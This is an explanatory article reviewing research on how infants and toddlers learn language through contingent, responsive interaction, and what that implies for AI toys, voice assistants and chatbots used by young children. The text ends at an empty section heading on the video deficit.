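# What infant and toddler learning research implies for conversational AI around young children

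## How young children learn to talk, and the machines that now talk to them

Conversational AI is software that takes in speech or text and generates its own replies. Today it usually does this with a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of its input. Most adults first used conversational AI by typing, but it now also runs in plush toys, kitchen speakers and phone apps, where children who cannot read yet can talk to it. Developmental psychologists have studied for decades how children of that age pick up language and social skills, and have found that much of this learning depends on other people. Children learn to talk mainly from partners who answer them. Researchers still largely don't know whether a machine that answers can partly fill that role or interferes with it. They have studied learning from people extensively, and television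 and robots a fair amount, but have done very little research on language models and children under three.

### From cooing to conversation

Young children (those under six) change so fast that a finding at one age may not hold a year later. Researchers therefore usually divide them into infants (under 12 months), toddlers (1 and 2 years) and preschoolers (3 to 5 years).

Newborns attend to human voices within days of birth. According to the outline of typical development in *Aberrant Development of Speech Processing in Young Children with Autism*, infants start making vowel-like sounds at about 3 months and babbling at around 6. They coo, making a soft, repetitive sound, before they babble in strings of syllables such as "ba, ba, ba".

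Infants understand words well before they can say them. At about 5 months, they recognise the sound of their own name. *Speech Production From a Developmental Perspective* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 6- to 9-month-olds saw two pictures and heard a question such as "Where's the apple?" For many of the pairs, they looked at the correct picture more often than expected by chance. *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain* describes how young infants can tell apart many speech sounds that nobody around them uses, but gradually lose this ability between 6 and 12 months while getting better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language. For example, an infant in a Japanese-speaking home gets worse at hearing the difference between English "r" and "l".

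Children say their first words at around 12 months, when they already understand perhaps 60 to 90. According to the timeline in *Development of categorical speech perception in Mandarin‐speaking children and adolescents*, they produce 200 to 300 words by the end of the second year and about 1,000 by the end of the third. The growth is uneven. *Speech and Language Developmental Milestones*, an American health institute's guide for parents, lists only eight to ten words as the milestone for 18 months. Around the second birthday, most children start joining words ("more milk").

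Conversation in the adult sense comes later still. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes developmental milestones, which its *Important Milestones* defines as things that 75% or more of children can do by a given age. The milestones for age 3 include having a conversation of at least two back-and-forth exchanges, according to Understood's *Developmental milestones for 3-year-olds*, which reproduces the CDC list. Those for age 4 include pretending to be something else during play, such as a teacher. Those for age 5 include keeping a conversation going for more than three exchanges and telling a story with at least two events, according to the State of New Jersey's *CDC Developmental Milestones*. So a two-year-old may manage only a single exchange with a product marketed as conversational.

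Babies begin back-and-forth exchanges with their parents long before they can use words. *Screen use by children aged under five* (2026), by a British expert panel called the Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group, describes parents and babies taking turns cooing to each other and later using words.

### The terms researchers use

Suppose a 10-month-old looks at a passing dog and says "ba", and her father immediately says, "Yes, a dog!" His reply is contingent, meaning that it depends on what she just did, comes soon after it, and fits it in content. The same words ten minutes later would come too late to be contingent, and a toy playing the alphabet song right after her "ba" wouldn't qualify either, because the song is unrelated to the dog.

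A conversational turn is one exchange in which a child and a partner speak within a few seconds of each other ("Where's teddy?" "Under bed"). Researchers count turns because a recorder worn in a child's clothing can pick them up all day. Joint attention, in which two partners attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does, is harder to count. An example is a toddler who points at the moon and then checks that grandma is looking too.

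Child-directed speech is the slower, higher-pitched, simpler and more repetitive way people talk to young children, as in "Are you hungry? Are you? Yes, you're hungry!"

Research on screens also uses the terms "video deficit" and "transfer". The video deficit is young children's tendency to learn less from a screen than from the same event live. A toddler who watches an aunt open a latched box at the table may copy her straight away, but may not be able to open it after watching the same thing on a tablet. The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group notes some evidence that the deficit lasts until about school age. Transfer means using in one setting something learned in another. A child who learns "zebra" from an app has transferred the word if she can name the animal at the zoo, rather than only tap the right picture in the app.

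### How a talking toy works

An AI toy is a physical toy with conversational AI built into it or connected to it. AI toys and voice assistants go through much the same steps to reply to a child. For example, a preschooler might tell a plush rabbit, "Bunny is... um... sleepy."

A microphone picks up the child's voice. Some devices start recording when someone presses a button or says a wake word such as "Alexa". Others keep the microphone open, and Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from an American nonprofit that reviews children's media, warns that some toys listen constantly. Software then has to decide when the child has finished speaking. The simple method is to wait for a stretch of silence, commonly a second or less, but a pause in mid-sentence, such as after "is", may look like the end of the sentence.

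Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, with far more errors for very young speakers than for adults. The text goes to a language model, usually on a company's servers, which is why most of these toys need an internet connection. The model also receives hidden instructions from the toy's maker, such as to act as a cheerful rabbit, use short sentences, and change the subject if the child asks about knives. The model generates a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it through the toy. Some newer systems combine speech recognition, reply generation and voice synthesis in a single model that takes in sound and produces sound.

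Memory is optional. A system with memory stores transcripts or notes from earlier sessions and adds them to the model's input next time, so the rabbit can ask on Tuesday about Monday's trip to the swimming pool.

The delays at each step add up, and an early mistake affects every later step. If the recogniser mistranscribes a child's words as "Bunny is slippery", even an excellent language model will produce an irrelevant reply. A toy with only a microphone also cannot detect where a child is looking or pointing, so it misses most of what joint attention requires. Some toys have cameras, but a camera adds privacy problems and does not by itself show the child that anyone is looking at the same thing.

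### Four places a child meets one

AI toys get the most news coverage. Fairplay, a campaign group, wants parents to avoid them. Its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) describes them as chatbots inside plushies, dolls, action figures or robots, built to communicate like a trusted friend, and says that companies market them for children as young as infants. Products include Miko, a small robot, and Grem, a plush toy from Curio Interactive. The maker knows that the user is a child and can write the chatbot's hidden instructions accordingly. But a toy is also the product a child is most likely to use alone in a bedroom.

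Anyone in the room can use a household speaker, and the device may not recognize who is talking when a toddler asks for a song or a parent sets a timer. Its presence alone can affect a child's early vocabulary. Axios' *Chatbots' new job* retells an anecdote about a reporter who used Amazon's assistant constantly and found in 2018 that "Alexa" was among the first four words her toddler understood.

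When a child uses a parent's phone, the chatbot on it is set up for an adult, with the parent's account, settings and any stored memory. Some companies bar children under 13 from their general chatbots. But Sweta Shah, who studies early childhood at the Brookings Institution, points out in Brookings' *AI and toddlers* (2026) that the device at home may belong to a parent or an older sibling, and that the young child will use it anyway.

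Reading and tutoring agents keep to a limited set of topics. Examples include an app that listens to a five-year-old sound out words and Luka, a penguin-shaped robot that its makers sell as a reading companion. The range of things such an agent might say is small enough for its maker to check most of them.

On the same Brookings podcast, the psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek makes a related distinction between "social companions" and learning products. She considers the companions more dangerous and would keep them away from young children, but she sees real potential in the learning products. The distinction is useful, but marketing blurs it, because plush toys marketed as friends are usually also marketed as a way to learn the alphabet.

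### How many young children use them

Good data on young children's use of conversational AI are scarce, because the main surveys either start at an older age or cover something broader than language models. The best breakdown by age comes from Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, a survey of 3,054 US parents of children aged 12 and under in May 2025. Among parents of a child under 2, 12% said the child used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, compared with 27% for ages 2 to 4 and 36% for ages 5 to 7. Pew asked about AI chatbots only from age 5 up, and 3% of parents of 5- to 7-year-olds said their child used one. About four in ten parents of a child under 2 said the child used a smartphone, though that includes use for photos and videos as well as anything that talks.

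Other figures are higher. Brookings' *Generation AI starts early* (2026) reports that about six in ten children aged 2 to 8 use voice assistants. Pew found only 46% even at ages 8 to 10, so the older children in Brookings' range cannot explain the whole gap. Differences in question wording or sampling must account for some of it.

SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* describes a survey of 1,004 US parents of children aged 0 to 8, conducted in the first week of December 2025. Fifteen percent had already bought an AI toy and another 10% definitely planned to, Klein (2026) reported in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*. The more widely quoted "nearly half" includes parents who had only considered buying one. These figures don't measure how many children use the toys, and many toys presumably go unused within months. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact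 of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) puts worldwide sales in 2025 at an estimated 22 million, but doesn't break the figure down by the child's age.

The evidence on learning agents is weaker. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reports that 29% of 1,578 US parents of children aged 8 or younger said their child had used AI for school-related learning, a category that applies more to seven-year-olds than to toddlers.

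British data have the same gap. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 65% of parents of children aged 6 months to 2 years say their child goes online, but its figures on AI use begin at age 8. A poll by BSI, the British standards body, found that half of 1,000 parents had an AI-enabled toy or device for their child, but its definition included tablets and the children were as old as 16.

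So Pew's voice-assistant figures are the best guide for children under six, but they are already going out of date. They date from spring 2025. Amazon has since been moving its speakers, including the children's models, to Alexa+, which runs on language models, so a family may have acquired conversational AI without buying anything.

### The 2025 warning, and why the old advice does not settle it

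The public debate about AI and the youngest children began in earnest on 16 September 2025, when 19 authors, many of them leading developmental scientists, published a short statement about AI use from birth to age 3. In *Scientists issue urgent warning about AI and young children*, Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025) based their concern on how much children develop in that period. Developments in the toy industry partly explain the timing. OpenAI had announced a partnership with Mattel in June, and by November "social companions" for young children had flooded the market, as Hirsh-Pasek (2026) recalled in *When AI Goes to the Nursery*.

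Three days after the statement, some of its signatories set out their reasoning in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact* (Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2025). They argue that babies need replies with human timing, which is slightly irregular, and that a machine's timing may be too perfect. They also worry that a toddler used to a partner that never tires or objects may be badly prepared for the two-year-olds at childcare. They cite decades of work on human interaction, along with research comparing children who stayed in Romanian orphanages with children who moved to foster care. The orphanage research shows the effects of severe social neglect, but it cannot show how half an hour a day with a talking toy rabbit affects a child whose family also talks to her. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows.

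Official advice since then has mostly been cautious. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) recommends no AI toys at age 5 and under, and the Canadian Paediatric Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* gives the same advice for children under five. Some lawmakers want to ban the toys outright. The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group found no convincing evidence on the impact or safety of AI chatbots and toys for under-fives, so it told parents to keep them away from young children until more is known. The group presents this advice as a precaution and did not find that the products cause harm.

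Older screen rules can't fill the gap either. The American Academy of Pediatrics based its 2016 limits on "research on TV viewing", the pediatrician Libby Milkovich says in *New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* (Coffey, 2026). The academy's new technical report, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (2026), counts AI and interactive agents as part of a child's media and calls screen time the tip of the iceberg. Many AI toys have no screen, and their makers advertise that as an advantage.

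The more important difference is that a language model, unlike a television program, can respond to what a child says. Preschool television has long imitated conversation. The host of *Blue's Clues* asks a question, waits, and then praises the answer, whatever the child at home said and even if the child said nothing. If the video deficit comes from the lack of a real reply, a language model might reduce it. But if it comes from the absence of a person who can look at the child, hold them and share their interest in something, better replies may do little for learning while making the machine harder to stop using.

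## What a prompt, fitting reply does for early speech

Whether a machine's replies can help a child learn to talk depends on what people's replies do. Caregivers answer about 30% to 50% of the sounds infants make in everyday interaction, according to *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* (Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek, 2024) reviews an 11-country comparison, which found that mothers in every country most often answered within two seconds. The few machines used in studies of such replies were simple devices without a language model.

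### How a reply could teach

Suppose a 12-month-old picks up a spoon and says "buh", and a second later her mother answers, "Spoon! You've got the spoon." The child is still paying attention to the spoon and to the sound she made. Because her mother is talking about that same spoon, the child has little guessing to do about what the word refers to. She also hears a clear example of speech right after her own attempt. And because her "buh" got an answer, she may well try again, which gives her mother another chance to reply. One such exchange probably teaches very little. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek describe early word learning as a matter of repetition, in which a child hears the same word with the same object many times before learning the pairing.

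Adults, more than children, keep these exchanges going. Wass, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Contingency and Synchrony*, review recordings of toy play in which children aged 5 to 14 months rarely followed their partner's gaze. The adults adapted to the children instead, and when they talked about the toy a child was playing with, the child stayed with it longer. A toy with only a microphone can't adapt in this way because it can't see what the child is playing with.

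A good reply is well timed, fits what the child is doing or saying, and is warm in its smile, touch and tone of voice. The first two qualities make it contingent. Attentive parents supply all three at once, which makes them easy to confuse and hard to study separately. But a reply can have some without the others. If a grandfather says "Oh, a lovely spoon!" four seconds late over a bad phone line, his reply is warm and fitting but poorly timed. Henning and Striano, in *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, cite earlier research in which mothers' promptness was not associated with their warmth.

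Separate evidence suggests that a reply's fit with the child's attention also matters. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek describe an experiment by the psychologist Michael Tomasello's team in which toddlers aged 14 to 23 months learned the names of new objects better when the adult followed their attention than when the adult tried to redirect it. Outside the laboratory task, Akhtar and colleagues found that toddlers whose attention adults redirected at 13 months had smaller vocabularies at 22 months, according to their caregivers.

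### Putting a number on timing

Counting replies overstates contingency, because an adult who talks all day will often happen to speak just after the child does. One correction is to subtract how often the adult speaks anyway.

In a hypothetical afternoon, an infant vocalises 100 times, and her father speaks within two seconds after 60 of those sounds. He also speaks in 20% of randomly chosen two-second windows that afternoon, so his contingency is 0.60 minus 0.20, or 0.40. If an audiobook playing in the room has speech in 60% of random windows, it will also have speech after about 60% of the infant's sounds. Its raw count matches the father's, but its contingency is about zero.

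| Partner (invented figures) | Speech within 2 s of the infant's sounds | Speech in random 2 s windows | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Audiobook | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Fast talking toy | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The toy in the last row scores about twice as high as the father, but the formula measures only timing. If the toy follows every sound with "Great job! Let's count to ten!", its replies are prompt but almost never fit. To measure fit, someone has to listen to the recording and judge each reply against what the child was doing. By that measure, 50 of the father's 60 replies might fit, compared with 5 of the toy's 95. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the toy as highly responsive by quoting only its timing score.

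### Mothers who answered on cue

The best evidence that the timing of replies changes infants' sounds comes from two experiments by the psychologist Michael Goldstein and his colleagues. The first, published in 2003 and described in Science News' *Babble Rousers*, involved 30 infants, averaging 8 months old, and their mothers. Each pair played freely for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, half the mothers responded to every sound their baby made by immediately smiling, moving closer and touching the baby, without speaking. The other mothers did the same when an experimenter cued them through headphones.

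The experiment is convincing because of how those instructions were timed. Ramírez-Esparza, García-Sierra and Kuhl (2017) explain in *Look Who's Talking NOW!* that, for the control group, the experimenter timed them to a different baby's sounds. With this design, called a yoked control, both groups of infants got equally many smiles and touches, but in the control group these were not linked to the infant's own behaviour.

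Infants whose mothers responded on cue vocalised more, and their sounds became more like speech. These infants produced more syllables such as "da" and "gu", breathed more deeply while vocalising and sounded less nasal. In the last ten minutes, when all the mothers played as they liked, they still produced more syllables than the other infants, although every infant had become quieter. The mothers had not spoken during the test period, so the infants had no speech to imitate. Since warmth was equal in the two groups, the difference must come from timing. We can't tell from this experiment whether prompt replies would have worked without any warmth.

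In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, Goldstein and Schwade (2008) had some mothers of 9.5-month-olds answer their babies' babble with a long, clear vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Mothers in yoked control groups said the same kinds of things, but on another infant's schedule. Infants who got prompt vowels produced a larger share of clear vowels, and those who got prompt words produced a larger share of consonant-vowel syllables. The yoked infants heard just as much speech but did not change the form of their babble.

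These infants picked up the pattern of their mothers' speech without copying the particular sounds. A baby who heard "doggie," for instance, might have said "baba" more often. Simple reward doesn't fully explain this. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* treats the 2003 experiment as a case of social reinforcement, in which a mother's smile rewards a good syllable. Reward could explain why infants with prompt mothers babbled more and better, but it less easily explains why two groups, both with prompt mothers, changed in different directions depending on what they heard.

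Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022) note in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* that the infants could probably already make these sounds, so the replies changed only how often they used them. The 2003 session lasted half an hour, and neither experiment tested whether the infants went on to talk sooner.

Recordings made in homes also suggest that some prompt replies don't help. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* compares replies to speech-like syllables with replies to less mature sounds. Infants had larger vocabularies when adults reworked or expanded on speech-like syllables and the infant then answered with more of them. Vocabularies tended to be smaller when adults echoed less mature sounds. These are only correlations, and parents of slower talkers have fewer speech-like syllables to answer, but the findings are a reason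 not to assume that every echo helps a child learn.

### Prompt replies without a person

Researchers have used simple machines to test whether prompt responses encourage infants to vocalise even when they don't come from a person. Keren-Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021), in *Did I just do that?*, gave 6-month-olds an iPad that showed colourful shapes when they vocalised. The infants vocalised more within a single five-minute session, even though the shapes provided no warmth or speech to copy.

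Goldstein's laboratory also tested infants' reactions to a remote-controlled car. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* reports that more than 60 infants aged 7 and 8 months spent ten minutes in a playroom with either the car or an unfamiliar adult. For some infants, the car rolled forward and played a vowel sound after they babbled, about as often as their own caregiver would have responded. For others, it did so on a yoked schedule that didn't depend on their own babbling. Then the car or the adult stopped responding for two minutes. Infants in every group became more vocal, but those with the responsive car reacted most strongly. They grabbed it, moved it and "babbled like crazy at it", in Goldstein's words. They had apparently come to expect the car to respond, even though it had no face.

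The 2026 experiment by Diprossimo and colleagues used a commercial toy, a plush monkey that moves its head and repeats whatever it picks up. Thirty infants aged 5 and 6 months sat in front of it for three minutes with no adult in view. Their vocalising rose by about 5% with each successive 15 seconds. But there was no yoked group, and the rise was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the first 15 seconds. The infants also kept vocalising at about the same rate after the experimenter switched the monkey off. Another 24 infants fussed or cried so much that the session ended early.

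These machine studies show that infants quickly notice when something responds to them, and at this age it needn't be a person. They show much less about learning language, because the researchers measured how often infants vocalised and what the infants expected, and none of the experiments taught an infant a word. Goldstein thinks the car experiment probably wouldn't work with two-year-olds, so it is poor support for claims about toys that speak in sentences to older children.

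### Delaying and replaying a mother

Other researchers have tested whether infants notice when the timing of a familiar person's responses is wrong. In the 1980s, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had mothers and their 2-month-olds interact over live video, then showed each infant a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier. Her face, voice and affection were the same, but she no longer responded to what the infant was doing. The infants looked away more and seemed unhappy, and the experiment became a standard demonstration that babies expect replies almost from birth.

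Murray and Trevarthen's finding turned out to be hard to repeat. They had tested only a handful of infants and always played the recording after the live period. Young babies get tired and fussy within minutes, so they might have looked away from a live mother by then too. In two similar experiments published in 1998, Rochat, Neisser and Marian found no sign that 2-month-olds could tell the live mother from the recording. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues, in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2-month-olds* (1999), did find that infants of this age were sensitive to the change from live to recorded. To deal with the fatigue problem, Stormark and Braarud, in *Behavioral responses to in and out of phase communication*, alternated three live periods with two replayed ones for infants of 2 to 3 months. An infant who misses the mother's replies should recover when she returns live, but a tired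 infant should not.

Henning and Striano changed only the timing of mothers' replies to their infants. They tested 34 infants at 3 months and 29 at 6 months. Mothers and infants talked over linked screens for four minutes, and for two of those minutes the infant saw and heard the mother one second late. She was still responding to the infant, so the content of her replies was as fitting as before. The infants looked at their mother 57.9% of the time when she was live and 41.9% when she was delayed. They smiled and vocalised about as much in both conditions. When the experimenters delayed the infant's image instead, the mothers behaved as usual.

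A one-second delay, which is short for a voice product, can reduce an infant's attention to their most familiar face. These experiments measured looking, smiling and vocalising over a few minutes, so they don't show whether the infant learns less. The findings at 2 months are mixed, so the claim about attention is safer at 3 months.

By 5 months, infants' expectation of a response is easier to see. In the still-face procedure, a parent plays normally, then stops responding and holds a blank expression. Diprossimo and colleagues review several studies in which 5- to 6-month-olds vocalised more while the parent was unresponsive, as if trying to get the parent to respond again.

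An infant's replies also affect the adult. Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues describe an experiment with infants of 2 to 4 months in which mothers used more child-directed speech when they saw their infant live than when they saw a recording without knowing it. An infant who responds gets more of the speech infants like to hear. Developers can program a language model to speak slowly and in a high voice, but that is different from adjusting moment by moment to whether the baby is enjoying it.

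### What counts of conversational turns can show

The experiments so far cover only minutes of interaction. To study periods of months or years, researchers use day-long counts of conversational turns. The usual software counts a turn when one speaker follows the other within five seconds. It doesn't check whether the reply fitted what came before, or correct for how much the adult talks anyway.

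In the longest follow-up, published in 2018, Gilkerson and colleagues recorded 146 infants and toddlers monthly for six months and tested them again at ages 9 to 14. After the researchers adjusted for family income and education, conversational turns at 18 to 24 months accounted for 14% to 27% of the later differences in IQ, verbal comprehension and vocabulary. That corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which is high for a measure taken a decade earlier. But only some of the 146 children were that age during the recordings, and small groups tend to produce unstable estimates.

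A 2020 meta-analysis of children under four, by Wang, Williams, Dilley and Houston, found more modest correlations with language skills, about 0.3 for conversational turns and about 0.2 for the number of adult words. A correlation of 0.3 means that turns account for about 9% of the variation in children's language skills. The results support the idea that back-and-forth talk matters more than the amount of speech, but the gap between the two correlations is small.

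Romeo and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 36 children aged 4 to 6 while the children listened to stories. Those who took part in more conversational turns at home showed more activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in language, regardless of family income or how many words adults spoke around them. This activity also statistically explained part of the link between conversational turns and the children's verbal scores. The scans can't show whether the difference in turns or the difference in brain activity came first.

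Studies of parents' responsiveness find large differences as well. Catherine Tamis-LeMonda and her colleagues followed children from 9 and 13 months. According to Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek, children whose caregivers were in the most responsive tenth reached milestones such as first words and word combinations four to six months before those whose caregivers were in the least responsive tenth. Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues recorded 30 children at 11 or 14 months and again at 33 months. Those who had heard more child-directed speech while alone with one adult used more words at 33 months. In earlier work, the team found no such association when children heard this kind of speech in a group of adults.

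None of this proves that turns improve children's language. Most obviously, a talkative child draws more talk. A turn also requires the child to speak, so a count of turns is partly a count of the child's own speech, which it is supposed to predict. Donnelly and Kidd (2021) followed 122 Australian children from 9 to 24 months and found that more turns predicted faster vocabulary growth and that larger vocabularies predicted more turns. *Building language learning* (2024) describes a similar loop for attention, in which attentive infants get more back-and-forth exchange, which in turn supports their attention.

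Shared genes are a further problem, because parents who find language easy may both talk more and pass on the genes that made it easy. Studies of adopted children remove that explanation, since the parents and children are not genetically related. Coffey, Shafto, Geren and Snedeker (2022) studied 46 children whom American families had adopted from China and Eastern Europe, and found that vocabulary grew faster in children whose adoptive mothers used longer sentences. But this study was about the complexity of the mothers' speech, so its results may not carry over to conversational turns.

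Randomised trials are the best way to test whether responsive talk speeds up early vocabulary. McGillion and colleagues taught one group of parents, when their infants were about a year old, to notice what the infant was attending to and talk about it. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek report that among poorer families, children of the trained parents were on average four months ahead in vocabulary at 18 months. In the original 2017 results, the advantage had disappeared by 24 months. Diprossimo and colleagues cite another trial, in which coaching parents from when their infants were 6 months old increased conversational turns and raised vocabulary at 18 months. Responsive talk therefore probably speeds up early vocabulary, at least for a while. The trials don't isolate the effect of timing, because a parent who learns to follow a child's interests may also talk more, smile more and put the phone away.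 A toy company also can't cite the trials as evidence for its product, because they trained people.

### Children whom adults seldom address

Children can learn language without frequent, directed, contingent talk. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) made day-long recordings of 10 children under about three in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to these children for less than four minutes an hour, but the children still babbled, said their first words and began combining words at about the ages typical of Western children.

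The sample is small, and those milestones are coarse and could hide differences in vocabulary. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012) studied another Mayan community, in Yucatán. Only about a fifth of the speech that 13-month-olds there heard from adults and other children was addressed to them, compared with about two-thirds in the American families in the study. The number of different words adults addressed to a Mayan child at 24 months predicted the child's vocabulary at 35 months, but overheard speech did not.

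Children can also learn from speech they overhear. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001) had an adult use a new word while talking to another adult, with a child nearby. Children of about two and a half learned new words for objects and actions as well this way as when the adult spoke to them directly. Children who had just turned two could also learn words for objects this way, but the results for actions were less clear. The conversations were unusually easy to follow because the children watched live people handling visible things in a quiet room.

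Both kinds of evidence show that children can learn to speak without hours of responsive talk from adults. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that such talk speeds up some parts of learning, especially vocabulary. It is also hard to find children who get no contingent replies at all. A Tseltal infant on her mother's back may hear few words addressed to her, but her mother shifts, feeds and comforts her in response to what she does, and older children play with her.

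Infants also seem able to learn that their actions have effects after little chance to practise. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* reports on 3-month-olds in Tajikistan who spent much of the day with their limbs bound in traditional cradles. Placed on the floor with a ribbon tying one ankle to a hanging mobile, they soon kicked more with that leg. The finding concerns kicking rather than speech, but it suggests that this ability is robust. A family that talks to a baby less than experts recommend therefore has little reason to buy a machine to make up the difference.

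### Is human timing usefully imperfect?

Even the most responsive parent misses some of what a baby does and responds to the rest with varying delays. Roche and colleagues fear a machine would lack this irregularity, and a respectable theory supports the idea that infants benefit from it. Only an infant's own body responds perfectly to her movements. When she kicks, she always sees and feels the kick, whereas other people respond often but unreliably. She could use this difference to tell herself apart from others, and might come to prefer partners who respond imperfectly because she can learn more from them.

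Some experiments fit the first part of that theory. *Self or (M)other?* describes one in which 5-month-olds looked longer at video that didn't match their leg movements than at live video of their own legs. Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues, in *Facing the perfect contingency*, found that even 9-week-olds responded differently to their own live image and to a replay of it, though they tested only 14 infants. So infants can detect perfect contingency, but a preference for video that doesn't match at all isn't evidence that they learn best from a partner whose responses fit most of the time.

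Bornstein and Manian (2013), in *Maternal responsiveness and sensitivity reconsidered*, filmed 335 mothers at home with infants of about 5 months and measured how contingently each mother responded. Separate observers rated how sensitive she was. Sensitivity ratings rose with contingency up to a point, then fell for the mothers who responded most contingently. This is the best evidence that a parent can respond too much, but it reflects what trained adults consider good parenting. The analysis did not include the infants' later speech.

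The monkey experiment contains a small hint that near-perfect responding doesn't put infants off. The toy answered 74% of sounds within three seconds on average, but it detected some infants' sounds more reliably than others'. The infants whose sounds it detected most reliably vocalised slightly more than the rest, though the difference was well within what chance could produce. The car experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers set the car to respond about as often as a caregiver would.

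The argument also mixes the claim that a partner should leave some of a child's sounds unanswered with the claim that the delay before each answer should vary. If irregularity were all that mattered, manufacturers could add either kind to a toy with a few lines of code. Roche and colleagues cite no experiment for either claim. A direct test would give two groups of infants the same number of equally fitting replies, with a regular delay for one group and an irregular delay for the other, and compare their babble afterwards.

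## Live speakers, recordings and video calls compared

Most of the experiments on prompt replies measured how much infants babbled or where they looked. Other researchers have given children something specific to learn, such as a foreign speech sound, a new word or the hiding place of a toy, and compared a teacher in the room with a recording of the teacher or a live video call. The teachers were all people, so these studies are not direct evidence about language models. The video calls are still useful for thinking about conversational AI, because a caller can reply to a child without being in the room.

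### Twelve sessions of Mandarin

The best-known of these experiments concerns foreign speech sounds, which infants get worse at telling apart between 6 and 12 months. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse that decline in American infants from English-speaking homes. The infants were 9 months old at the start and came to a laboratory 12 times over four weeks. At each visit, a native Mandarin speaker read them picture books for 10 minutes and played with toys for 15, addressing them by name and often making eye contact. A control group had similar sessions in English.

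The researchers then tested the infants on two Mandarin consonants that English lacks and differ only in how quickly the sound swells. Each infant heard one syllable repeated and learned that a mechanical toy would start up whenever the syllable changed to the other. Turning towards the toy after a change, and not at other times, suggested that the infant could hear the difference. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives, even though the test came 2 to 12 days after the last session.

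In a second experiment, other 9-month-olds got the same number of sessions from DVDs. The DVDs showed the same four speakers with the same books and toys, filmed so that the speaker seemed to look at the infant. One group watched the DVDs, and another heard only the sound. Neither did better than the infants who had heard only English. The recordings contained more Mandarin than the live sessions, about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000, so too little Mandarin can't be the reason.

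This result supports a narrower claim than "babies need a live person to learn language," which people often cite it to prove. Only 10 of the 16 infants who started the live Mandarin sessions finished the study, compared with 28 of the 32 in the DVD groups. If the more easily upset infants left the live group, those who remained may have been better learners. The live English control group lost nearly as many infants, so comparing the two live groups is sounder than comparing the live Mandarin group with the DVD groups.

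The live sessions also differed from the recordings in several ways. A speaker in the room could reply, wait, and notice what an infant was looking at. Infants also paid more attention to live speakers, which observers rated at about 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. Attention can't be the whole explanation, since infants attended far more to video than to sound alone but learned no more from it. No group saw a live video call, so the experiment can't show whether the speaker's replies or her presence made the difference.

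### Kuhl's social gate

Patricia Kuhl's explanation starts from statistical learning, in which infants keep track of which speech sounds are common and which tend to follow one another. They can do this from a loudspeaker when researchers use a handful of made-up syllables, but natural speech is much messier. Kuhl (2008) argues that learning from natural speech requires more than computation. Her proposal, known as social gating, is that interaction with a person determines whether infants' learning mechanisms operate on the speech they hear.

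Kuhl and colleagues suggested two ways that social interaction could determine whether infants learn from speech. A person may make an infant more alert and motivated, so the infant learns more from whatever she hears. A person may also provide information. When a speaker looks at a toy train while naming it, an infant who follows the speaker's gaze gets a clue about which part of the speech is the word for it. A lively machine might make an infant more alert and motivated, but it could give this clue only if both it and the infant could see the train.

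In a 2018 study by Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl, nine-month-olds touched a screen to play short clips of Mandarin speakers, either alone or next to another infant. The brain responses of infants who had company suggested more mature processing of the sounds, according to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018). The other baby could not have taught them Mandarin, so the benefit fits the idea that company raises arousal and arousal helps learning. The screen also responded promptly to infants who were alone, so a responsive machine helped less by itself than with another baby present. However, the study measured brain responses, and a more mature response to a consonant is much less than knowing a word.

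Newer brain research also suggests that social interaction supports language learning, but the evidence is less direct. Bosseler, Meltzoff and colleagues (2024) recorded 5-month-olds' brain activity during social and nonsocial interactions and found that the responses predicted the children's language skills more than two years later. This is a correlation, and infants who respond strongly to people may learn to talk faster for other reasons, such as having parents who talk to them more.

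There is also evidence that infants can learn some things without live social interaction. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes infants of 8 to 10 months who regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In another experiment, 12-month-olds picked up foreign musical rhythms from a CD that played at home while their parents went about their routine. If social interaction does gate learning, it probably matters more for speech than for faces or rhythm. Even for speech, children don't always have to take part in the conversation, since toddlers can learn words by overhearing adults.

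### The size of the video deficit

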